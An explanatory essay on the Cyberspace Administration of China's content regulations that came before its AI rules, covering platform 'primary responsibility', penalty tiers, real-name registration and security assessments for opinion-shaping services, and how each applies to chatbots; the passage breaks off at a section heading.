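# The Cyberspace Administration of China's Content Rules Before Its AI Regulations

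## The regulator, its legal powers and the responsibility of platforms

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of online content. Since 2022, it and other ministries have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and AI companions. Those rules build on older regulations that Chinese authorities wrote for websites, forums and social media. Four ideas recur in the older regulations. Platforms are responsible for what their users post, and users must register under their real identity. Services that can shape opinion or mobilise people must assess their own security. The regulations also divide content into what regulators encourage, what they want limited and what they ban. Platform responsibility underlies the other three ideas, because the state requires companies to check identities, assess security and sort content.

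### A Party office and a state agency

In May 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up the State Internet Information Office, the CAC's forerunner. In 2014 the Communist Party created a leading group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping, and the office became its staff. That August the State Council authorised the office to manage online content nationwide and enforce the rules on it. The Party turned the leading group into a permanent commission in 2018.

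The outcome is one organisation with two names, the CAC on the state side and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission on the Party side. Zhuang Rongwen heads it under both names and is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, according to the *Guangming Daily* website's report of a June 2026 meeting (光明网, *中央网信办召开全国网络生态治理工作会议*, 2026). The organisation can make binding rules and punish companies as a state agency, and it also carries out the leadership's policy on public opinion as a Party office. Its remit covers everything online, including what newspapers and broadcasters publish there, although separate ministries license print and broadcast media.

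*源清流清乾坤朗* (中央网信办, 2026), a commentary on the CAC's site, repeats the division of labour that Xi set out in 2018: Party committees lead, the government manages, companies perform their duties, society supervises and users discipline themselves. This division places companies below the Party and the government.

### Why the rank of a rule matters

By December 2025, China had more than 180 laws and regulations on cyberspace, according to a CAC count reported in Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026). They differ considerably in legal force. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest, followed by the State Council's administrative regulations. Departmental rules, made by ministry-level bodies such as the CAC, rank below both. Normative documents rank lowest. These are the opinions, notices and guidelines in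 which an agency explains what it expects.

The penalties that a legal document can create depend on its rank. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, only a law may provide for detention, while a State Council regulation may set any other penalty. Where neither covers a matter, a departmental rule may set a warning, a public criticism or a modest fine, which the State Council has generally capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) since 2021. A normative document may not create any penalty. To threaten a large company with a serious penalty, the CAC therefore has to rely on a law.

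The generative AI rules illustrate this constraint. The CAC's draft of April 2023, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), set its own fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for cases that no higher law covered, and the top of that range is exactly the ceiling. The final text dropped the fine, as the Library of Congress's *China* (2023) records, and refers officials to the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes for penalties. Where those laws set no penalty, officials may warn, criticise, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

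Enforcement seems to follow the same pattern. In September 2026 the CAC published ten sample cases, reported by Xinhua's website in 新华网, *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). The six cases that ended in fines all involved breaches of laws, mostly on network security and personal data. The two AI cases cited only CAC rules. One company received a warning and the other had to take its app offline. Two cases are too few to establish a practice, but they fit what one would expect from the ranks of the laws and rules.

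The CAC's main AI rules are all departmental rules. They took effect on these dates:

- **1 March 2022:** recommendation algorithms. These rules introduced algorithm filing, the registration of an algorithm with the CAC.
- **10 January 2023:** "deep synthesis", meaning deepfakes and other synthetic media.
- **15 August 2023:** generative AI services offered to the public, issued with six other regulators.
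- **15 July 2026:** human-like interaction, meaning AI companions, issued with four other bodies, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists.

### From a list of banned content to primary responsibility

Platform responsibility began with a State Council regulation of September 2000 on internet information services. Article 15, in the translation on the World Intellectual Property Organization's website, lists nine kinds of content that a provider may not produce, copy or spread. Some are fairly definite, such as state secrets, pornography and gambling, but others could cover a great deal, such as harm to the dignity or interests of the state, or rumours and the disturbance of social order. The ninth covers anything that other laws and regulations prohibit.

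Article 16 required a provider that found such content on its site to stop transmitting it at once, save the records and report to the authorities. News sites, publishers and bulletin boards also had to log what they carried and keep the logs for 60 days. A provider that ignored Article 16 faced an order to correct the failure and, in a serious case, the loss of its permit or the closure of its website. The duty began only when the provider discovered the content, and it applied only to content that "clearly" fell within the list.

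The Cybersecurity Law, passed in November 2016 and in force from June 2017, made this duty statutory. Article 47 required network operators to strengthen their management of what users publish. When they discovered banned information, they had to stop it, delete it, keep it from spreading, save the records and report it. The law dropped the word "clearly" and added fines.

At a symposium in 2016, Xi Jinping said that internet companies should take "primary responsibility" (主体责任) for online content while the government strengthened its supervision. Under the CAC's later rules, primary responsibility means that a platform answers to the regulator for managing the content it carries, whoever wrote it.

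The fullest official statement of the doctrine is a CAC guideline of 15 September 2021. It sets ten tasks for platforms:

1. grasp what primary responsibility means
2. improve community rules
3. manage accounts
4. strengthen content review
5. raise the quality of content
6. keep its distribution in order
7. control key functions of the service
8. operate lawfully
9. protect minors
10. build up staff

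Several of the guideline's requirements go well beyond deleting posts. Chinascope's *China Stepped up Control of Web Contents* reports that under the guideline, platforms should keep credit records on users and files of their violations, put a chief editor in charge, have humans review more of the content and keep updating their databases of violations. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog steps up regulation on online platform operators* (2021) reports that the guideline also demands strict real-identity registration and limits on how long minors can use a service. The CAC openly stated its political aim of holding platforms to the correct political direction and guidance of public opinion.

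Because the guideline is a normative document, it carries no penalties. It matters in practice because of the laws above it. A company that has built none of the systems the guideline describes will struggle to persuade an official that it has "strengthened management" under the Cybersecurity Law.

### A defamatory post that nobody has reported

Suppose a user posts a false claim that a named shopkeeper sells stolen goods. The shopkeeper has not seen the post, and nobody has complained. Is the platform at fault?

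The platform is probably not liable to the shopkeeper. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, is similar to European law on this point. The platform becomes liable for the harm if it receives a notice and fails to act in time, or if it knew or should have known about the post and did nothing. Without notice or knowledge, the shopkeeper's claim is against the author.

A platform's position towards the regulator is different. Slander is on the 2000 list of prohibited content, and the CAC's rules expect platforms to review posts and patrol their pages in real time, without waiting for a complaint. If officials find a slanderous post before the platform does, they can treat it as evidence that the platform's review has failed. The platform might reply that its statutory duty to delete begins only when it discovers the post, and the wording of the law gives that argument some support. But officials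 would then accuse it of poor management, and not having known about the post is a weak defence to that charge.

This double standard is central to Jufang Wang's 2022 working paper, *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*. Wang, a former senior news editor in China, disputes the common label of "strict liability", which earlier comparative research had contrasted with the broad immunity of American platforms and the conditional liability of European ones. Wang argues that Chinese platforms may be strictly liable to the government for some banned content, especially politically sensitive content, but only conditionally liable to people whose rights a post infringes. A platform would therefore clearly be liable for a post attacking the leadership, but its liability for an unreported slur on a shopkeeper is borderline.

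Wang explains the doctrine of primary responsibility by comparing platforms with older media. Every Chinese newspaper and broadcaster has a sponsor, such as a Party department or a state-owned enterprise, which bears ultimate responsibility for what the outlet publishes. The big social media platforms are private companies and have no sponsor. Primary responsibility can be seen as a substitute, because the state lacks an owner's control over the platforms and instead makes them directly responsible for content. Wang notes that platforms still keep more discretion than newspapers do. Platforms generally do not moderate posts by official media and government accounts, beyond running them through keyword filters, so the doctrine mainly affects ordinary users.

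In Wang's view, the purpose of the controls is to manage public opinion, which would explain why they are tightest on news. Private platforms may host news or republish it from approved sources, but they cannot obtain a licence to gather it.

### The argument from scale and the problem of over-removal

The practical case for the doctrine is that only platforms can moderate content at the scale required. In an article translated by Cowhig (2026), Zhuang claims that campaigns between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million items of illegal and undesirable information and led to action against 170 million accounts. The removals average roughly 450,000 items a day. No agency could read and judge posts at that rate, but platforms already hold the data, run the filters and can delete posts.

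A 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI gives some idea of how regulators and platforms divide the work. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), officials in Beijing directed platforms to upgrade their review systems, officials in Shanghai pushed them to conduct internal audits, and the companies expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices. By the regulator's own count, the campaign removed 5.61 million items. That total doesn't distinguish correct deletions from mistaken ones, so it supports the claim that only platforms can act at this scale, but not that they act well.

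Critics worry that the rules push companies to delete lawful posts. A company that leaves up a banned post risks a fine, a suspension or worse. In 2016 a court sentenced the chief executive of the video service Kuaibo to three and a half years in prison over pornography on its platform. Deleting a lawful post risks only annoying a user, so when the categories are as loose as "social order", the safest choice is to delete whatever looks doubtful.

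The logic is persuasive, but the evidence is mostly indirect. One recent episode fits it. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable the customised AI agents in their chatbots shortly before the human-like interaction rules took effect in July 2026. The rules do not ban such agents. They apply to services offering sustained emotional interaction and exempt customer service, work assistance, education and research, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The companies seem to have removed more than the rules required in order to avoid breaking them. They may also have made an ordinary business decision, if detecting distress and interrupting long sessions cost more than the feature earned.

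However, Wang observes that large platforms such as WeChat and Weibo often let through individual commentary that challenges the official account of events, at least for a time and sometimes deliberately. Contentious posts attract the attention that platforms depend on. Platforms probably do over-remove content, but unevenly, and most on topics that are politically dangerous and have little commercial value.

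### Higher fines from 2026

How readily companies delete content when in doubt should depend partly on the penalty for leaving it up, and for years that penalty was low. Between January and November 2021, regulators fined Weibo 44 times, for a total of 14.3 million yuan, or about 325,000 yuan per fine. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in force since 1 January 2026 have changed the scale of penalties. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* translates the text of the decision, which keeps the duty to stop, delete, record and report unchanged as Article 49 but rewrites the penalties, now in Article 69.

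| Breach of the duty to handle banned content | Company fine before 2026 | Company fine from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | None; warning and order to correct | Up to 500,000 yuan (minimum 50,000 if imposed) |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 100,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan |
| Particularly severe impact or consequences | No separate tier | 2 million to 10 million yuan |

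In the most serious cases, the maximum personal fine for responsible managers and staff has risen from 100,000 yuan to 1 million. Officials can now close apps as well as websites. The duty to deal with violations and report them dates from 2016, although Bird & Bird's *Key Revisions and Compliance Recommendations of the PRC Cybersecurity Law* presents it as new. The penalty clause now also covers a failure to report. A company of Weibo's size can afford even a 10 million yuan fine, so the personal fine may matter more to whoever decides whether a doubtful post stays up.

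Formal penalties are the smaller part of enforcement. In 2025 the CAC's local branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). China Daily (2026) gave the same totals from the CAC's annual report in April. They cover data security and personal information as well as content. There were about eleven summonses for every fine, which suggests that the CAC usually relies on talks, in which officials explain what is wrong and the company agrees to fix it. Platforms have the right to challenge penalties in court but seldom do.

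### Who is the producer of a chatbot's answer?

On a social network, the doctrine treats the user as the producer of content and the platform as responsible for managing it. Generative AI does not fit this division, because the company's own model composes the text. Article 5 of the CAC's April 2023 draft would have made anyone using generative AI to provide chat, text, image or audio services responsible as the producer of the generated content. The draft expressly included companies that offer a model through a programming interface for others to build on.

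Article 9 of the final measures keeps the principle but changes the wording. Providers "bear responsibility as the producers of online information content in accordance with law", in the translation that AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces, and must fulfil duties of online information security. The term "producers of online information content" replaces the phrase about content generated by the product. It comes from the CAC's 2019 provisions on the content ecosystem, where a producer is anyone who makes, copies or publishes content online. The new wording ties the provider to an existing set of duties, and "in accordance with law" suggests that the article was not meant to create a separate liability for every objectionable output. Companies that supply a model through an interface are still covered, now through the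 definition of a provider in Article 22.

Article 14 adapts the 2000 procedure to AI models. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities.

If a chatbot, rather than a user, invents the story about the shopkeeper and the stolen goods, the provider can no longer argue that a separate author broke the rules first. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the author as soon as the text appears, even if nobody at the company has read it. The Civil Code, not the CAC's measures, governs whether a court would also award the shopkeeper damages.

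## Real-name registration

Under China's real-name rules, online services must verify users' identities before they can post, though users may still display a pseudonym. Regulators call this "real name backstage, voluntary front stage" (后台实名、前台自愿), a phrase that appears in Article 7 of the CAC's 2018 rules for microblogs, translated in DigiChina's *Microblog Information Service Management Regulations*. Real-name registration lets the authorities hold the user who wrote a post accountable, as well as the platform, which bears primary responsibility for it.

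Real-name registration is easy to confuse with two other practices. Since late 2023, Weibo and other large platforms have publicly displayed the real names behind certain influential accounts that cover politics, finance and similar subjects, while ordinary users keep their pseudonyms. Platforms must also label accounts with the approximate location users are connecting from, which does not reveal who they are.

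### From internet cafés to national law

Real-name registration is older than the CAC. *Real-Name Registration Rules and the Fading Digital Anonymity in China* (Lee and Liu, 2016) traces it to 2003, when the government ordered internet cafés to collect customers' identification. Universities began registering the users of campus bulletin boards in 2005. Early attempts to extend registration to the wider public failed. In 2006 Beijing dropped a scheme for bloggers after protests from users, news media and technology companies, and in 2009 Hangzhou passed a regulation but then decided not to enforce it.

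The growth of microblogs led officials to try real-name registration again. China had 250 million microblog users by the end of 2011, about four times as many as a year earlier, and during that year many of them had criticised the official response to disasters such as the Wenzhou train collision. On 16 December 2011 Beijing issued rules whose Article 9 required microblog users to register with their real identity information. Users who had not done so by 16 March 2012 were to lose the ability to post or repost, according to *Chinese Authorities Implement Real Name Microblog Regulations* (2012), a report from the CECC, a US government commission on China. Guangdong enforced the same deadline. The four largest microblog companies were all based in Beijing or Guangdong, so these local rules reached most of the country's microbloggers.

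National law followed on 28 December 2012, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted a decision on protecting online information. Paragraph 6 requires providers of internet access, phone lines or online publishing services to obtain users' true identities. In 2013, the telecommunications ministry wrote detailed rules for phone companies, which are translated in DigiChina's *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations*. By September 2015, sellers had to use an electronic reader to check the identity card of anyone buying a SIM card.

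The CAC's account name provisions took effect on 1 March 2015. Article 5 applied the backstage principle to blogs, forums, messaging services and comment sections, and platforms had to verify users before approving their accounts. The provisions also banned nine types of name, which largely follow the State Council's 2000 list of prohibited content. Platforms had to review avatars and profile descriptions too (Data Protection Report, 2015). The provisions particularly targeted impersonation, and *Offensive nicknames pulled from the Internet* (Gao and Cao, 2015) gives "Obama" and "Putin" as examples of names that users could no longer take. Users also had to promise in writing not to challenge the political system, according to *China tightens rules on Internet use, online comments* (McDonald, 2015).

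Platforms deleted more than 60,000 accounts in the days before the provisions took effect and more than 7,000 in the following month, according to Global Voices' *New Internet Rules in China Target Usernames, Avatars as Subversive Tools* (2015). These figures measure the purge of account names, not how many users had verified their identity.

Article 24 of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law established the identity duty in its present form. A network operator that provides internet access, phone service, "information publication or instant messaging" must require users to give true identity information and refuse service to anyone who withholds it. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, shows that this is Article 26 in the amended law. The 2016 law set a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for refusing to correct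 a breach or for a serious breach. The CAC's *互联网跟帖评论服务管理规定* (2017) applied the duty to comment sections by barring platforms from offering comments to unverified users.

The CAC's most recent general rules on accounts date from 1 August 2022. According to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Provisions on Internet User Account Information (2022)* (2022), platforms must verify individuals by phone number or identity card number, and organisations by their registration code. Any occupation shown on an account must be the user's real one, so only a doctor may register as "doctor". Platforms must also show the location of the user's IP address on the account page. The public sees only this location, usually a province or, for users abroad, a country, although China Daily describes the rule as a duty to show the address itself.

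A location label can show that someone who claims to be at the scene of an accident is posting from 1,000 kilometres away. But it is weak evidence, because a proxy server can change the label and an honest witness may have travelled home before posting.

### What each party can see

Suppose the user who falsely accused a shopkeeper of selling stolen goods registered on a microblog service with a mobile number, posts as "Night Heron" and lives in Chengdu. The shopkeeper and other users see only the pseudonym, the posts and a label reading "Sichuan". To sue, the shopkeeper would have to ask a court to make the platform disclose the user's details.

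The platform sees the phone number and the IP addresses Night Heron connects from, and the Cybersecurity Law requires it to keep network logs for at least six months. The platform may never learn Night Heron's legal name, because a code sent by text message proves only that the user controls the number. The phone company has the name because it had to check an identity card when it sold the SIM card.

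If the police investigate, they can combine the phone number and logs from the platform with the name from the phone company. Article 30 of the amended Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support and assistance when those agencies investigate crimes or protect national security. The records will lead to somebody else if Night Heron borrowed the SIM card or bought a ready-made account.

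### Accountability and its costs

Officials have justified the rules as protection against fraud, libel, pornography and rumour. The underlying argument is that people behave better when the authorities can find them. A Beijing official said in 2011 that the microblog rules would protect users' interests and make the web more credible.

South Korea offers the best available test of that argument. Its 2007 law required users to verify their identity before posting on large websites, with the stated aim of curbing online abuse. Lee and Liu cite Korean research that found defamation was about as common before the law as after it ended. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck the law down, partly because it found that the benefits did not justify the restriction on speech. The Korean result may not fully apply to China, because Korean users could move to foreign websites that ignored the law,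 while China blocks most of the popular alternatives. Chinese users also have more to fear from the police.

The main objection to real-name registration is that users will fear reprisals. Human Rights Watch argued in response to the 2012 decision that this fear would suppress criticism even if the law was not energetically enforced. It cited Yang Dacai, a safety official in Shaanxi who lost his post in 2012 after a photograph showed him smiling at the site of a fatal bus crash and users then found pictures of him wearing several expensive watches. People who post such material have good reason to hide their names from officials.

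The state-run *Global Times* editorial *互联网实名认证* defended identity checks for comment sections but accepted that they somewhat reduce online discussion. It argued that most of the lost comments are casual remarks by people who can't be bothered to register, while committed commentators keep posting. But a witness to an accident or a junior employee with an incriminating document may also want to post only once, so losing occasional contributors could do more harm than the editorial suggests.

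Identity checks also create data worth stealing. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million South Korean users. A Chinese company that collects identity card numbers takes on the same risk and the expense of protecting the data.

### Why companies were slow to comply

Lee and Liu use the term "Network Authoritarian Model" for the way the Chinese state relies on companies to police the internet. Identity checks, like content moderation, pose a problem of scale. Companies want to stay in a very profitable market, so the state can make cooperation a condition of doing business.

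Real-name registration threatened the profits that were supposed to motivate companies to cooperate. Sina, which ran the largest microblog service, feared that identity checks would drive users away. It admitted in a 2012 regulatory filing that it had not fully implemented them, citing users' habits, the nature of the product and unclear instructions. It also warned investors that the authorities might shut the service down. They did not, perhaps because closing a service with hundreds of millions of users would have caused more public anger than the anonymous posts did.

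Companies also lacked a reliable way to verify the identity details users gave them. South Korea had directed users to a public website that certified their identity, but China had no equivalent. Users could generate plausible identity card numbers with free software or buy false details from underground dealers. Lee and Liu draw on company filings, press reports and earlier research, mostly from before 2016. Their evidence shows that compliance was poor but not what share of accounts remained unverified.

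SIM card registration probably changed this more than any rule addressed to platforms. Once phone companies had checked their customers' identities, a platform could verify a user by text message, without handling an identity card. The phone companies bore most of the cost. People who registered falsely then relied less on invented numbers and more on traded SIM cards and accounts.

### The effect on what people post

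Lee and Liu cite preliminary research by King-wa Fu, Chung-hong Chan and M. Chau (2013), who found that politically sensitive microblog posts fell significantly after enforcement began in 2012. This is the most direct evidence that the Chinese policy discouraged speech, but the cause of the fall is hard to isolate because censorship and fear of arrest could have reduced sensitive posts on their own. Two weeks after the March deadline, Sina and Tencent suspended comments on their microblogs for three days during a crackdown on rumours of a coup.

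Sina failed to enforce the rule, and if many users could still post without verification, any chilling effect must have come partly from the announcement. Lee and Liu also note that online activism did not decline significantly after 2012, and they consider the long-term effect unclear. The rule could still have had a chilling effect if people avoided the most dangerous subjects but stayed active on others. This evidence is of limited use for understanding users today, who have lived with phone-based checks for years.

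### A national online identity

Since 15 July 2025 the state has offered its own service for online identity checks. *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), issued by the Ministry of Public Security, the CAC and four other bodies, sets up the service, which gives people a "network number" and a "network certificate". The number is a string of letters and digits that identifies a person without showing their name or identity card number. A user who chooses the service proves their identity to the state, which then confirms it to the platform.

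If a platform has to verify a user but has no legal need to keep identity documents, it receives only the result of the check. It may not also ask the user for their identity details unless the user agrees or a law or State Council regulation provides otherwise. If Night Heron had registered this way, the microblog service could have known that the account belonged to a verified person without holding that person's identity details.

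Under the measures, the service is voluntary for both users and platforms. Platforms that join must give equal treatment to users who verify themselves by other means. The service addresses the concern that companies will leak identity documents, but it does little for people who fear the state. It also concentrates sensitive records in a single system. The measures limit that system to the information needed for authentication and forbid other uses without separate consent, again with an exception for laws and State Council regulations.

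The Ministry of Public Security's draft cybercrime law, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, published for comment in January 2026, could weaken the voluntary principle. Article 17 would let authorities require providers to recheck the identity of users with risky accounts through the national service or similar means. Article 16 would replace the single check at registration with "dynamic" verification, repeated when an account behaves abnormally and more often in places or periods with high levels of cybercrime. Platforms would have to restrict, suspend or end service to users who failed verification, although users could object and have the decision reviewed.

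Other clauses in the draft target the trade in accounts. Article 12 would ban false registration, buying or renting accounts in breach of the rules, and holding large numbers of other people's accounts without good reason. Individuals could face fines and, in serious cases, up to 15 days' detention, a penalty the CAC could not create in its own rules. Platforms that failed to verify users could be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, ten times the maximum in the 2016 law. Article 51 would also specify the help that network operators must give investigators, including technical interfaces and decryption.

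### Identity checks for AI users

The deep synthesis rules extend the identity requirement to AI. Article 9 requires providers to verify users by phone number, identity card number, organisational code or the national identity service, and bars them from letting unverified users publish information. If somebody uses such a service to make and post a fake video of the shopkeeper, the police can look for that person in the same way as for Night Heron.

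Article 9 of the April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures contained a similar duty. In DigiChina's translation, it required users to provide real identity information in accordance with the Cybersecurity Law. The final measures omit that clause. They require providers to sign service agreements with registered users but do not expressly require real names.

The omission probably changed little for public chatbots. The deep synthesis rules cover text generation and question-and-answer systems, so their identity requirement still applies. The Cybersecurity Law also applies when an AI service lets users publish content or message one another. It applies less clearly to a private conversation with a chatbot, because the user publishes nothing and messages no one else. The deleted clause would have clearly covered such conversations by requiring identity information from every user of a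 generative AI service.

The draft cybercrime law would make the identity of chatbot users more useful to the police. Article 42 would require AI providers to detect and block users who commit offences through their services or mass-produce malicious code. Providers would have to keep records of this behaviour and report it to the authorities, even if the user had never published anything.

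## Security assessment of services that can shape opinion or mobilise people

Security assessment is meant to take place before a post causes trouble, whereas real-name registration helps the authorities trace the user afterwards. The service provider reviews its own controls over users, content and mobilisation, usually before launch, and reports the results to the authorities.

### The 2017 rule for online news

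The CAC required security assessments for online news, the field it controls most tightly, before extending them to other services. The news rule, translated in DigiChina's *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017), took effect on 1 December 2017. It applies when a news service adopts new technology or adds functions that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

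The news service must assess the new feature itself, fix any risks it finds and write a report. Within 10 working days of finishing, it must ask the CAC or a provincial office to carry out an official assessment. Officials have 45 working days from receiving a complete file to finish that assessment. If they find risks without adequate safeguards, the service may not use the feature until it has fixed them. A service that refuses, and so no longer meets its licence conditions, may have to stop updating its news and may eventually fail to renew its licence.

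The rule does not expressly require a news service to wait for the official result before launching. But its ban on using faulty features refers to those the service plans to add, so the drafters probably expected officials to decide first, which makes the assessment close to prior approval for news services.

### What the 2018 Assessment Provisions require

The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the 2018 Assessment Provisions on 15 November 2018, and the provisions took effect 15 days later. They extended self-assessment well beyond news but, unlike the 2017 rule, did not include an official assessment after it.

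Article 2, as translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps (small programs that run inside another app). It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinion or can move the public to take part in particular activities. The translation renders the verb in the last phrase as "incite", which suggests wrongdoing. The Chinese verb, 发动, is more neutral and could also describe recruiting volunteers for a blood drive.

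Under Article 3, a provider must carry out an assessment when:

- it launches such a service, or adds such a function to an existing one
- new technology causes a major change in the service's public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity
- a marked increase in users causes such a change
- illegal or harmful information has spread, showing that existing controls cannot contain it
- the CAC's local office or the police, at prefecture level or above, demand an assessment in writing

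The provider must file its report before launching a service or introducing a new function or new technology. In the other cases, it has 30 working days.

Article 5 lists eight things to assess:

1. whether the provider has enough security staff and content reviewers
2. how it verifies users' identities and keeps their registration details
3. how it keeps logs of users' activity, devices and posts
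4. how it deals with illegal and harmful information in account names, groups, posts and comments
5. its technical measures to protect personal data, stop harmful information spreading and avoid losing control of social mobilisation
6. how it handles complaints
7. its arrangements for giving the CAC technical and data support
8. its arrangements for giving the police and state security agencies the same support

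Most of these items check whether the provider meets duties that other rules already impose. DigiChina notes that the provisions add no new restrictions on content. Mobilisation appears only in the fifth item, and the provisions include no method for measuring the risk of losing control of it. The last two items also test how readily the state can get data from the company.

The provider may carry out the security assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. It submits the report through a national website to the local CAC office and the police, who review it on paper. They can order a new assessment, ask for explanations or inspect the company. They normally carry out inspections together and without disrupting the company's business. If a service poses a major risk to national security, social order or the public interest, provincial authorities must have experts examine it. The provisions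 do not require a provider to wait for approval before it launches.

The sanction for refusing to carry out an assessment is weak. Under Article 13, officials announce on the national website that the service has security risks and place it under supervision and inspection. The provisions set no fine for the refusal itself.

Providers must conduct the assessments, and must do so themselves, but some English accounts make the duty sound weaker still. Here 自行 means "by oneself", and LexisNexis correctly translates it as "on its own". The China Media Project translates it as "voluntarily", so its version says that providers "must voluntarily conduct" assessments.

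Even large companies were slow to comply. In March 2021, more than two years after the provisions took effect, the CAC and the police summoned 11 companies that had not completed assessments of voice chat or deepfake features, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens security assessment of voice software, apps involving 'deepfake' tech* (2021). The group included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China had blocked the American audio app Clubhouse the previous month, after users discussed Xinjiang, Taiwan and Hong Kong on it. Chinese companies were building imitations. Shen, in *Beijing sharpens focus on deepfake use, social audio apps*, reports that officials told the companies to submit their results and disclose plans for new services of this kind.

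### A video app that adds group chat

Suppose a short-video app decides to add group chat. Short video is on the Article 2 list, so the provider should have filed a report when the app launched. Chat groups are also on the list, so the provider must file another report before turning on group chat. It has to consider whether it has enough reviewers to check group names and messages, and what it would do if a group began organising a street gathering.

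A year later the app has 20 million users. This growth requires another assessment only if it causes a major change in the app's public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity. The provider can argue that little has changed if most of the new users only watch cooking videos, but this is much harder to argue if they have formed thousands of large neighbourhood groups.

The provisions set no user threshold, and when a service grows gradually, it is not obvious when the period of 30 working days begins. A cautious provider would file early. If a provider does not file, officials can send a written demand for an assessment.

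### Opinion attributes and mobilisation capacity

The provisions cover any service that has either public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity. A service has public opinion attributes if people can use it to speak to an audience, and social mobilisation capacity if it can get people to act. A comment section under a news article mainly has public opinion attributes. A sign-up page for a march may have only social mobilisation capacity, if visitors can register but cannot comment.

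An online shop's review page is a borderline case. The Chinese word for public opinion, 舆论, usually means the public's views on matters of common interest, which hardly describes an ordinary product review. But customers could use the same page to accuse the shopkeeper of selling stolen goods and call for a boycott. Because the definition depends on what a service makes possible, a cautious provider would assess a page that allows written reviews. The case for skipping the assessment is much stronger if the page allows only star ratings.

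The definition lists chat groups without specifying who can join them, so it is unclear whether it covers office messaging tools. Its general part refers to the public, which does not include the employees of one company. A tool restricted to a single employer should therefore fall outside the provisions, although they contain no explicit exemption for it. A tool that lets anyone register and create groups across companies is effectively a public messaging service.

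### Do censors target mobilisation?

The provisions do not rank the ability to shape opinion against the ability to mobilise people, but research on censorship suggests that mobilisation worried the authorities more. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 and checked repeatedly whether censors had removed them. Censors removed about 13% of the posts studied.

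The researchers identified 87 bursts of discussion and classified the event behind each one. They then compared the share of posts censored during each burst with that on the same topic at other times. For events with the potential for collective action, such as protests or the arrest of someone who had organised them, the share was 27 percentage points higher on average during the burst. It was 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news. Posts that harshly criticised the government were no more likely to be censored than others.

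Some of the censored posts had no political content. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. Censors removed many posts about the rumour, apparently because it was mobilising crowds.

This method could not detect posts that websites held back before publication, so King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites, randomly assigning the content to accounts. Posts about four collective action events were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other current events. Whether a post supported or attacked the government made no clear difference. Automatic filters held back 40% of all submissions but were poor at identifying posts about collective action, so human censors mostly made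 that distinction.

Other researchers disagree about the motive. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this explanation with Tai (2014), which it quotes as concluding that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both findings could be right, since Tai's conclusion concerns news and the other studies concern social media posts. But a scandal about a leader can damage the Party's legitimacy without bringing anyone onto the streets. King and colleagues also found that censors heavily suppressed one kind of criticism, that of the censors themselves.

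Their studies do not measure self-censorship or the effect of arrests, and the posts they examine date from 2011 and 2013. The studies are good evidence that the authorities treated mobilisation as a separate danger before the CAC wrote it into the 2018 Assessment Provisions, but much weaker evidence of what platforms remove today.

### Can a private chatbot mobilise the public?

A chatbot is harder to classify than a forum because each user sees only their own conversation. The argument for applying the provisions to a public chatbot runs as follows:

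1. The provisions apply to any service that can move the public to take part in particular activities, whatever its format.
2. A service can do this by influencing many people separately, even if they cannot communicate with one another.
3. A public chatbot can give large numbers of people the same account of an event or the same suggestion about what to do.
4. A public chatbot therefore has social mobilisation capacity, and its provider must assess it before launch.

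The first premise follows the text closely, but the second is open to dispute. People often join a protest because they expect others to come, and a private conversation gives them little evidence that others will. A forum user can see hundreds of replies from people who plan to attend. But chatbot users can copy an answer into a group chat within seconds. Regulators seem to have had this kind of sharing in mind when they considered face-swapping tools in 2021. According to Caixin's *Clubhouse Knockoffs, ‘Deepfakers’ Land on Cyber Regulator’s Radar* (2021), people had used one such app to make videos of politicians and celebrities that went viral on social media.

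The third premise is plausible for a general chatbot with millions of users, but far less so for one that helps a few hundred people identify garden plants. The argument may also apply too broadly, because a search engine or a map can direct crowds to a public square as well. If every widely used source of information has social mobilisation capacity, the phrase excludes very little.

It is harder to argue that a chatbot has public opinion attributes. The 2018 definition depends on whether the public can express opinions through the service, and someone who complains to a chatbot about the government has no audience. A chatbot may well influence what its users think, but that is not the criterion in the definition.

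### How the phrase entered AI law

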